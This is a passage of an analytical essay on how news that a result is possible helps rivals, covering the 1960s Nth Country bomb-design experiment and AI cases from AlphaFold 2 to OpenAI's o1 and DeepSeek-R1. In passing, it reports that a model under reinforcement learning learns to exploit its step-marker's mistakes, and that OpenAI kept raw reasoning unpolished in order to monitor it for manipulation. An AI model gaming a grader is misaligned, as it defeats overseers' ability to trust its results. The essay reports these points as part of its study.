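Dobson recalled that remark decades later, and the censored report does not settle the matter. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the two Livermore reviewers thought the young physicists were overconfident in their prediction. He found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. His hunch was that it would have been much weaker than they hoped.

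Documents released since then favour the designers somewhat. According to a State Department notice from the period, they achieved a workable design, and Frank told his audiences that the experiment had succeeded. These are short official statements with the technical reasons blacked out, so they don't answer the reviewers' criticisms. Even if the explosion had fallen well short of the prediction, a country that built the bomb might still have frightened its neighbours.

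The participants thought they had two advantages over the Los Alamos scientists. They knew a bomb could be built, and they had 20 years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Dobson later said the big advantage was "that we knew it could work". Even General Groves, who wanted to keep everything else about the bomb secret, had said something similar in 1945. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes his testimony that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that this told the world's scientists more than anything else could have.

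But the experiment can't show which advantage mattered more. To find out, Livermore would have needed a second team with the same library that didn't know whether the task was possible, and by 1964 every physicist knew it was. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. And anonymous designers calculated reliable test results for them, which a small country would have had to get from its own experiments.

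The designers believed their fission bomb would be credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. They had known for more than a decade that both weapons worked. That knowledge helped them much more with the fission bomb, because the published literature covered far more of its design.

### Why so few countries built one

Designing a weapon also cost far less than making the plutonium for it. The experiment's own estimate was that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. National Security Archive researchers still regard access to nuclear material as the biggest obstacle for a country trying to become a nuclear power. Physicists in a small country could have matched Dobson and Selden's three person-years of design work and been no closer to a weapon unless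 their government was willing to pay for the rest.

Most governments that knew the bomb was possible never built one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and South Africa has given up the weapons it built. The countries that went ahead took very different amounts of time, although all of them had heard about Hiroshima at the same time. The news made a programme thinkable and gave the physicists a reason to persist, but its speed depended on how good the scientists were, how much the government wanted the bomb, and who gave them a hint. In the earlier model, most of these differences affect the budget and λ, the rate at which a team solves a feasible problem, rather than p.

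When Dobson and Selden finished in April 1967, the world had known for almost 22 years that an atomic bomb was possible, and five countries had tested one.

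## AI results shown before anyone outside could use the model

Countries that heard about Hiroshima needed uranium, reactors and a willing government before they could make much progress on a bomb. A company that hears about a competitor's AI model usually has engineers, data and chips at work already, so it can act on the news sooner. It may also have been close to the same result anyway. In the five cases below, outsiders learned what a model could do before they could use it. The important facts in each case are what the developer withheld, who matched the result and how soon, and whether the follower had started before it heard the news.

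### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years they hold a contest called CASP, in which research groups predict structures that nobody has published yet. At the fourteenth contest, in late 2020, Google's AI company DeepMind entered a system called AlphaFold 2, which was far more accurate than any other entry. DeepMind gave a half-hour talk about how it worked, but released no paper or code and set no date for either.

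The talk was a substantial hint. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five ideas that DeepMind described:

1. give the network the aligned sequences of related proteins, instead of statistics about them
2. use attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers, to link parts of the chain that are far apart
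3. process the sequence and a map of distances on two tracks that keep passing information to each other
4. refine the positions of the atoms directly with another network
5. train the whole system at once, working back from errors in the final 3D structure

These ideas left a lot to work out, and there was no published design to copy. Baek's group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had come second at the contest with an older method. It tried many ways of passing information between the parts, and its first two-track network did considerably better than its contest entry. Adding a third track for 3D coordinates improved the results again, and the group called the system RoseTTAFold.

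The group posted its work in June 2021, about six months after the contest. Its paper came out in *Science* on 15 July, the same day DeepMind published its own paper and code. UW Medicine said in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, though RoseTTAFold was still less accurate on the contest proteins. Baek and colleagues thought hardware might explain some of the gap, because DeepMind had reported using several graphics chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip. RoseTTAFold was accurate enough to help solve four crystal structures that researchers had been unable to solve with earlier models.

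GeekWire quotes Baker as saying of DeepMind, "Our work is really based on their advances." In an email quoted in Starkville Daily News' *Researchers match DeepMind’s AlphaFold2 protein folding power*, he said his group had started from DeepMind's "high level concepts" and added a lot of its own brainstorming. This is the clearest acknowledgement of debt by a follower in any of these cases, but Baker was crediting DeepMind's ideas, which the contest rankings alone would not have given him. The rankings proved that accurate prediction was possible. According to Baek and colleagues, it was still unclear whether anyone outside a world-leading deep-learning company could do it. In the model of the research race, an academic laboratory therefore still could not set p, its estimate of the chance that it could reach the goal by a route open to it, at 1.

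The rest of the field had the same hint. From mid-May to mid-June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat all the other prediction servers in a continuous public test on 69 medium and hard targets. Some of the other groups may have had better systems in progress. Still, the group that gained most in those six months had already been second best, which suggests that a hint helps a rival more if it has the skill to use it.

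### Sora and the video models of 2024

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI showed videos made by Sora, a model that turns a written description into a clip up to a minute long. Earlier models had produced only a few seconds, according to nss magazine's *How Kling beat Sora in the AI race*. OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until that December, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here, with a Turbo version to boot*. Tom's Guide's *Forget Sora — Kling is a killer new AI video model* attributed the delay to safety and to the need to make Sora faster and cheaper.

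OpenAI withheld Sora's weights and "model and implementation details", but its report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), gave rivals a good deal of useful information. It described Sora as a diffusion transformer, which is a transformer trained to turn noise into a clean picture. Sora compresses a video, cuts it into small patches of space and time, and processes the patches much as a language model processes fragments of words. OpenAI also said that it had trained another model to write detailed captions for all the training videos, and that training on videos in their original shapes worked better than cropping them to squares.

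The most useful part for a rival may have been a set of clips that showed the same scene at different stages of training. The quality improved markedly as OpenAI used more computation. Rivals could learn from the clips, as they could from a scaling chart, that the method worked and what to spend money on.

Competitors soon presented their own models. The Chinese start-up Shengshu showed Vidu in April, and Google showed Veo in May. On 6 June, 16 weeks after Sora, the Chinese video-sharing company Kuaishou unveiled Kling. It said the model used technology similar to Sora's and could make high-definition videos up to two minutes long, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024). People in China could try Kling while Sora and Veo were still closed to the public. The companies' clips allow only a rough comparison of the models, because each company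 chose its own best ones. Kuaishou opened a web version in July that made videos of up to ten seconds, according to The Decoder's *Impressive Kling AI video generator now available internationally* (2024).

Others had taken the same route before Sora appeared. A team led by Renmin University had already written a paper on diffusion transformers for video. Renmin University of China's *Chinese University Creates Sora-like Video Diffusion Transformer, Paper Accepted by ICLR 2024* presents that paper as an explanation of OpenAI's choice. The university was promoting its own researchers, but the paper shows that the design was not secret. Google's researchers had published a video diffusion model in 2022, which OpenAI cited, so Google was certainly working on video before February 2024. It is less clear when Kuaishou began. Sixteen weeks might be enough for a company with a huge library of short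 videos and a team in place, but it would be very tight for one starting from nothing.

Sora therefore comes close to the condition in which an existence proof should help most, where the method is available to everyone but few people believe in it. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, written soon after the announcement, concluded that diffusion transformers work well for video. OpenAI later made a bigger claim in *Sora 2 发布* (2025), the Chinese version of its Sora 2 announcement, which says that video generation first began to look feasible with the original Sora. That overstates Sora's role, because Runway and Pika were already selling video tools. Few people doubted that a model could make a short clip, but they had reason to doubt that more computation would produce a long, coherent one.

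A rival that gave up on video generation in February 2024, believing OpenAI had won with Sora, would have made a mistake. Kuaishou followed with Kling, which it had upgraded more than 30 times by July 2025 and which had over 45 million users by then, according to the Shanghai government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). An open-source project also took its name from Sora, and *Open-Sora Plan* (2024) describes its design. OpenAI closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026.

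### Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude and chose not to release it. A LessWrong commenter suggested that word of it had helped prompt ChatGPT, but gave this only about a 30% chance. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

If the guess is right, OpenAI can't have learned much from the news about what was feasible. Early in 2022 it had published a method for training a language model to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers, and it trained ChatGPT in much the same way. So it had the method and a strong model before it could have heard about Claude. A demo might have persuaded someone that ordinary people would enjoy talking to such a model, or that a competitor was about to launch one. Either would have made OpenAI hurry, much as the United States hurried after Sputnik to launch a satellite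 it was already building.

The gap between two releases can be a misleading measure of how quickly one lab copied another. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but it had the model before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT changed the case for releasing Claude.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked its proofs. Willison reproduces the announcement, in which an OpenAI researcher said the company would not release anything so good at mathematics "for several months". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted at the time that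 nobody independent had confirmed the result. Within days Google announced an officially marked gold for a model that had also solved five problems.

People disagreed about how surprising the result was. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* objected to the claim that it should not change the mind of "anyone paying attention". A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasoned that if OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 but would hold back the olympiad model for many months, GPT-5 might be well behind what the company had internally.

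It turned out that outsiders could get gold-level proofs from a model already on sale. Before the end of July, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported solving five of the six problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out before the contest. Gemini could spend only 32,768 tokens (fragments of text) on thinking about each request, and it nearly always ran out. Huang and Yang therefore split the work into steps:

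1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. A second prompt tells the model to act as a strict marker and list every error or gap.
4. The model corrects its solution, and the marking starts again.
5. The system accepts a solution only when it passes the marking five times.

The independent evaluators at MathArena had got only 31.6% of the marks with the same model and no such system, even after generating 32 answers to each problem and letting the model pick the best. Huang and Yang later also solved five of the six problems with xAI's Grok-4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out after the contest and might have seen the problems in training.

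Huang and Yang had been using their marking prompt since "well before IMO 2025", so this was parallel work. They chose when to stop and which solutions to present, and unlike Google they did not enter the contest. But MathArena then tested the Gemini version on a university-level competition, where it scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 people. OpenAI's announcement was therefore an existence proof of something two researchers could already nearly do with a public model.

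Four months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, had a model that solved five of the 2025 problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call Google's result "an existence proof that LLM-based verification of complex proofs is achievable" (an LLM is a large language model). Companies had trained models to solve math problems by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues had doubted that models could verify proofs because a proof often has no final answer to check, and researchers had long thought that a computer could not reliably judge a proof written in ordinary language.

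DeepSeek trained one model to mark proofs and another to check whether the faults it found were real, then rewarded a third for writing proofs that passed the marking. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, marked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

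DeepSeek had already built a system that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean. The news from the olympiad may have made it more willing to pursue proofs in ordinary language. But Shao and colleagues mention the existence proof in a review of related research, written after their own system worked, and they also cite Huang and Yang's results with a public model. They don't say they would have chosen differently without Google's gold.

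*DeepSeekMath-V2* came with its weights and training method, so other developers then had a method to follow. In December, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that a general-purpose model had scored 35 points on the same problems. In March 2026, Nvidia matched that score with a model of 30 billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's. Its report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), says people had thought only frontier companies and very large open models could reach this result.

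All these models took the 2025 exam after the problems and many solutions were public, so some of the answers may have been in their training data. The first match by an open model without this risk came at the 2026 olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system built on Nvidia's models, and the official markers gave it 30 points, one more than gold required. They modelled its search procedure on DeepSeek's and trained one of its three models on examples written by another DeepSeek model. By then OpenAI's and Google's announcements were a year old and can have contributed very little. Moshkov and colleagues relied on a published method and on distillation, neither of which an existence proof provides.

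### Claude Mythos Preview

Rivals learned about Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible because its website software made uploads public by default. One was a draft announcement of a model larger and more capable than Opus, then Anthropic's best. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was expensive to run and scored dramatically higher than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

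The draft gave rivals a hint about the model's size but did not explain how to build it. It was also more believable than most announcements, because a company that wants to bluff will normally publish its claims, and Anthropic had not meant anyone to read these yet. A sceptic could answer that the draft was still written to advertise the model.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic said the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while its previous best model had produced two. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also withheld from the public. Within weeks another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had matched Mythos on some tests.

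A developer can't imitate a model like this in weeks, because the training run alone can take months and the developer then has to refine and test the model. If OpenAI had decided on 26 March to copy Mythos, it would barely have started by the time GPT-5.5 came out. Nolan reports that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the first model it had trained directly to find software flaws and the first it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic were moving in parallel, and Anthropic seems to have known this, since it predicted a wave of models with similar abilities in its own draft.

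The news could still have changed what OpenAI did in those weeks. It could have released GPT-5.5 earlier than planned, tested it on the tasks Anthropic had made famous, or spent longer on cybersecurity in the last stage of training. It could also have adapted an existing model, and GPT-5.4-Cyber, judging by its name, may be an example. Anthropic's restricted launch may have made OpenAI more comfortable with restricting its own.

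The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use, according to Schneier on Security. That might mean Mythos was less of an advance than it looked, but the published examples were themselves hints. Once Anthropic had named a program with a 27-year-old flaw, Aisle knew there was a flaw to find. Aisle's success is weaker evidence that the same models would have found the flaw by searching thousands of programs that might contain none.

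### What the follow times can show

The table lists the main followers in the five cases. The private showing of Claude has no date to measure from.

| Result first shown | Follower | Follow time | Already working on it? | What it had besides the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold | About 6 months, with lower accuracy | Yes, ranked second | Five ideas from a talk |
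| Claude, privately, 2022 | ChatGPT | Unknown | Yes | Its own training method |
| Sora, February 2024 | Kling | 16 weeks | Unclear | The architecture and signs that it scaled |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Google | Days | Yes, finished | Nothing needed |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Huang and Yang | Under two weeks | Yes | A public model |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 months | Partly, with proofs in Lean | The choice of ordinary language over Lean |
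| Claude Mythos, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Weeks, on some tests | Almost certainly | Its own cybersecurity models |

The short times can't show that the news travels fast or has a large effect, because the first success also comes sooner when more companies are trying. Suppose ten companies could pursue a goal, and each one that works on it has the success rate used earlier, λ = 0.5 a year. A single company would take two years on average. If all ten worked at once, the first success would come after about 2.4 months on average.

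In a hypothetical industry where all ten companies are already working on the goal when the leader announces its result, the first match arrives about 2.4 months later, and the announcement has no effect on it. In a second industry, only two companies believe in the goal, and the other eight start when they hear the news. The first match again arrives after about 2.4 months, but without the announcement the two believers would have needed a year on average, so the news saves the field more than nine months. Only the counterfactual follow time, which is how long the first match would have taken without the announcement, distinguishes the two industries.

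Sometimes a rival follows so quickly that it must have started before the news. If a kind of model takes at least six months to build and a rival matches it after six weeks, the rival must have done at least four and a half months of the work beforehand. This is the argument about GPT-5.5, and it would also apply to Google's olympiad result. It doesn't settle the case of Kling, because nobody can say with confidence that a video company needs more than 16 weeks to build such a model.

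The table is also biased towards short follow times because it includes only results that became famous and that somebody then matched. It omits capabilities that nobody has matched yet, since they have no follow time, and cases where a company heard of a rival's success and dropped its own project.

The time each follower saved depends on where it stood on the day of the news, and these estimates are rough. The news saved no time for Google's gold or for Huang and Yang, because their work was finished or nearly so. It probably saved GPT-5.5 a few weeks at most. If hearing about Claude brought ChatGPT forward by three months, and the story has a 30% chance of being true, the expected saving is a little under one month. DeepSeek might have saved a few months by deciding sooner to work in ordinary language, although Huang and Yang's results would have pointed it the same way in July. Kuaishou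 could have saved anything from nothing to a year.

RoseTTAFold is the only case where a saving of a year or more seems likely, and much of that saving would be due to the five ideas. If DeepMind had shown only its scores, Baker's group would have known that a far better method existed, but would have had to search for it among everything the group had not tried.

Contests give the best evidence on whether news of a result helps rivals, because they show how far behind the nearest rival was when the result was announced. At the olympiad, two companies reached the same score in the same week, so neither could have learned from the other that the score was possible. At CASP14, the runner-up was Baker's group. Its entry was much less accurate than AlphaFold 2, so hearing about AlphaFold 2's result could have helped the group a lot.

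## OpenAI's o1 and the attempts to reproduce it

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and published its scores and a rough description of its training, but not the full method. After DeepSeek matched o1, it published a list of what it had tried and abandoned, which companies rarely do after catching up with a rival. The case gives some idea of how far published scores and a rough description can take a rival, and what the rival still has to find out for itself.

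### How reasoning models work

An ordinary language model begins its answer straight away. In 2022 researchers found that models do better on mathematics and logic problems if the user tells them to think step by step first. The working a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, in which the model may check a result, find a mistake and start again. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt.

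Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's team explains its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025):

1. The model gets a question with a known answer and writes 16 solutions, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A simple program gives a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
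4. The training adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a second reward for formatting the answer correctly. Nobody grades the chain of thought, but if long, careful reasoning leads to more right answers, the model gradually does more of it.

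If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. So the model must already solve some problems by luck. A model that solves a hard problem one time in six will produce at least one correct solution in 16 about 95% of the time, compared with 15% for a model that solves it one time in a hundred.

### Rumours of Q* and Strawberry

OpenAI's rivals had heard about something like o1 long before they saw it. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman, the press reported that the company had made a breakthrough known as Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* quotes the claim that it could "solve math problems that it hadn't seen before". According to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*,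 the problems were grade-school level and the model needed vast computing resources.

The evidence for the reports was weak. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two unnamed sources who said staff had written to the board about the discovery, and Reuters had not seen the letter. The Decoder noted that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter. Altman called the affair "an unfortunate leak", which suggests the reports had some basis.

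Rivals learned little about the method from this, so people tried to guess it from the name. One theory was that Q* combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with A*, a standard algorithm for searching through possible paths. By the summer of 2024 the press was calling the project Strawberry.

### What OpenAI published and what it hid

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users and some developers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in America. GPT-4o, the company's existing model, solved 9%. On a set of hard science questions, o1 outscored experts with doctorates.

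OpenAI also gave a substantial hint about its method. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process needed relatively little data. Two charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation used for answering, so rivals could see that both were worth increasing. OpenAI published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as well, which showed outsiders what successful reasoning looked like.

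Users of o1 saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished, and it did not want to show unpolished reasoning to customers. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training data or exactly what the reinforcement learning rewarded. The reward was the most important omission, because a developer could reward right answers, sound individual steps or something else, and the announcement was consistent with any of them.

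### The followers

On 20 November, ten weeks after the announcement, DeepSeek put its R1-Lite-Preview model on its website and said it performed about as well as o1-preview on mathematics. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, part of its Qwen family, later that month. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its weights, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5, which it said matched o1.

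| Model | Shown | AIME 2024, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |

These are the companies' own figures, and the exam was public before any of the models came out. R1 scored lower than o1 on the science questions, 71.5% to 77.3%.

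The full o1 went on sale on 5 December, according to the online chapter *Test-time compute*. For the 12 weeks before that, it was an unreleased model with published scores. The November followers had roughly matched the version they could try, and R1 reached the level of the full model less than seven weeks after the full model went on sale.

Most academic groups joined the effort after DeepSeek released R1. Within days, a small group at Berkeley cheaply applied R1's method to a tiny model on a simple number puzzle, and reported that the model learned to check its own work. These groups were following a published method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". OpenAI's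 announcement of o1 was widely read but had not prompted comparable work.

### The false leads

Many outsiders expected o1 to be more complicated than R1 turned out to be. One popular guess was that OpenAI had used a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the reasoning. *Test-time compute* recounts that in 2023 OpenAI published work in which GPT-4 wrote many solutions and a process reward model picked the best, which raised the score on a set of competition problems to 78.2%. Hunter Lightman, the lead author, was on the o1 team.

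The other popular guess was tree search, which the program AlphaGo had used to beat the best human players at Go. A program using tree search tries several possible next moves, follows the promising ones further and backs out of the others. Noam Brown, another member of the o1 team, was known for poker programs that relied on search. A rival could easily have taken the names on the team as a hint about the method. Even after the release, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as combining language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning".

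DeepSeek tried both ideas early in the development of R1 and dropped them. Its team reports three problems with marking steps:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Models did not mark steps reliably enough, and people could not mark enough of them.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the marker's mistakes, so the team would have had to keep retraining the marker.

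The team found step-marking useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth its cost in a large training run.

DeepSeek tried tree search by having the model break its answers into parts. A program then explored different continuations, guided by a second model that estimated how promising each one was. But language allows vastly more continuations than chess allows moves, and when the team limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also hard to train well, and AlphaGo's success had depended on repeatedly improving its own equivalent model.

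Rewarding right answers, the approach that worked, looked like a failure at first. DeepSeek tried it on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores hardly changed. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Gains came only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A team that could afford only the small experiments would have had good reason to abandon the approach.

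An existence proof was probably most valuable here. If DeepSeek ran the small experiments after September 2024, it knew OpenAI had made something similar work, which was a reason to try again at greater expense. But the team doesn't date its failures or say why it persisted. It also warns that its experience doesn't prove that step-marking and tree search can't produce good reasoning models. Moonshot said it also managed without either, so at least two companies ended up with a simpler method than most people expected.

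### What earlier work had made likely

Most of the ingredients were public before o1. STaR, a method published in 2022, had a model write chains of thought and then trained it on those that led to right answers. DeepSeekMath, a February 2024 paper, introduced DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the 16-solution procedure described above. In August 2024, Google DeepMind and researchers at Berkeley published a paper on using more computation when a model answers. *o1* (2024), an online guide to the model, quotes their finding that on suitable problems this could let a model beat one 14 times larger.

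Nobody had publicly shown that these techniques would raise a model's score on a hard exam from 9% to 74%. DeepSeek's team writes that few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. As with Sora, the method was largely available, but few people had committed to it.

The experiment was also cheap for a company that already had a strong model. According to Scientific American, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, the model it started from. The smaller figure presumably leaves out salaries and abandoned experiments. Even so, a company needs little confidence in an idea to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on it, so DeepSeek might well have tried this one without any news from OpenAI. The news could still have determined how many people and chips the project got.

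### Why it took only four months

In late December 2024, around the time DeepSeek released V3, Altman remarked that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. Wiener made the same argument, but Altman runs the leading lab and has an interest in making its followers' work look easy. His remark also doesn't distinguish the existence proof from the hint, both of which OpenAI had published on the same web page.

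The Q* rumour helps a little to separate them. For nearly ten months, rivals knew only that OpenAI had a model that was unusually good at simple mathematics, and no one released anything like o1. After the announcement, the first serious follower took ten weeks. This fits the idea that a vague rumour helps rivals much less than precise scores with a hint. However, grade-school mathematics was weak evidence of what the method could do, and the models rivals could start from also improved a great deal in those ten months.

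R1's starting model, V3, may explain its release date better than anything OpenAI did. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's later journal paper, explains why a good starting model mattered. He says that if the right answer to a problem is already among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. V3 was already better than GPT-4o at such problems. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later, so R1 could hardly have come out much earlier, whatever the company knew about o1.

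DeepSeek had its algorithm seven months before o1 appeared, which is good evidence of parallel work. The evidence that it was about to produce R1 anyway is weaker. Unlike the few weeks between the Mythos leak and GPT-5.5, ten weeks was long enough for a response, because the reinforcement learning was a small job compared with a full training run.

In January 2025, OpenAI suggested a less flattering explanation, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. DeepSeek's team acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them deliberately.

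That September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee at Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was good enough without such examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check the claim directly.

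DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, before any reasoning model existed for it to learn from. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without help from o1. It is weaker evidence about R1, because 22% is far below R1's 80% and the Qwen model could still have learned from ordinary OpenAI answers on the web. The result is also somewhat at odds with the team's report that its first 7-billion-parameter model barely improved, though a model specialised in mathematics would have guessed more correct answers for the training to reinforce.

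A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the AIME problems, while a model of the same size trained on R1's written reasoning solved 72.6%. OpenAI therefore probably protected something valuable by hiding o1's raw chains of thought. Because DeepSeek could not collect those chains in bulk, they are unlikely to have been its main source.

Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and nearly had the starting model, and OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to commit and pointed it to reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had published only the scores, a rival might have attributed them to a much larger model, an expensive library of human-written solutions or a specialised mathematics system. OpenAI's description made these explanations less likely, but DeepSeek still had to work out what to reward.

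R1 then affected OpenAI's own release plans. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) quotes Altman's reply to R1's success: "we will pull up some releases." OpenAI already knew that such a model was feasible, so it was hurrying because a competitor was closer than it had thought.

### A released model as a guide to unreleased ones

Anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could test o1-preview on their own problems. Within a day, sceptical rivals could see that the model was much better at mathematics and took longer to answer. If OpenAI hadn't released it, rivals would have had to trust the company's reported scores, and some would have waited for better evidence. Customers could also start paying for o1-preview at once, which made a competing model more valuable to build.

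OpenAI could have published o1's scores, the charts, the mention of reinforcement learning and the sample chains of thought without releasing the model. If DeepSeek's account is true, this information is what helped it, and it didn't need the model's outputs. A laboratory that announced a model like o1 in the same way but withheld it should expect rivals who believe the announcement to follow almost as quickly.

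The case can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. Google DeepMind was already publishing on the subject in August 2024, and DeepSeek had its algorithm, so someone would probably have found the method before long. Without o1, others might have taken six months or two years to get there. The failures with small models are a reason to lean towards two years, because a company that had heard nothing about o1 might have given up after them.

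## Existence proofs compared with other leaks

DeepSeek may have had more help with R1 than its own account suggests. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and did so to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek's team had told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek gained from using American models as well as from reading about o1.

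Existence proofs are the main leak only if they help rivals more than this kind of copying does, and more than departing staff, gossip, theft or published papers. Nobody has measured all of these on the same scale. Some have been measured well in other industries, but for others the only evidence is a claim by a company that believes it was wronged.

### What copying saves in other industries

The best measurements of imitation are about forty years old. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield reports a survey of firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. Fourteen of the products had not yet been imitated, so for those Mansfield relied on the innovating firms' estimates.

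The imitators in Mansfield's study had everything they could legally learn, from the news that the product worked to whatever they found by taking one apart. This saved them about 30% of the development time on average, less than the 50% Wiener credited to the news alone. But Mansfield timed each imitator from the start of its own research. If a firm had dismissed the product as impossible for ten years and began work the day after it went on sale, his figures would not include those ten years. The 30% therefore estimates how much leaks help firms that would have tried anyway, and omits the benefit to sceptics, whom an existence proof should help most.

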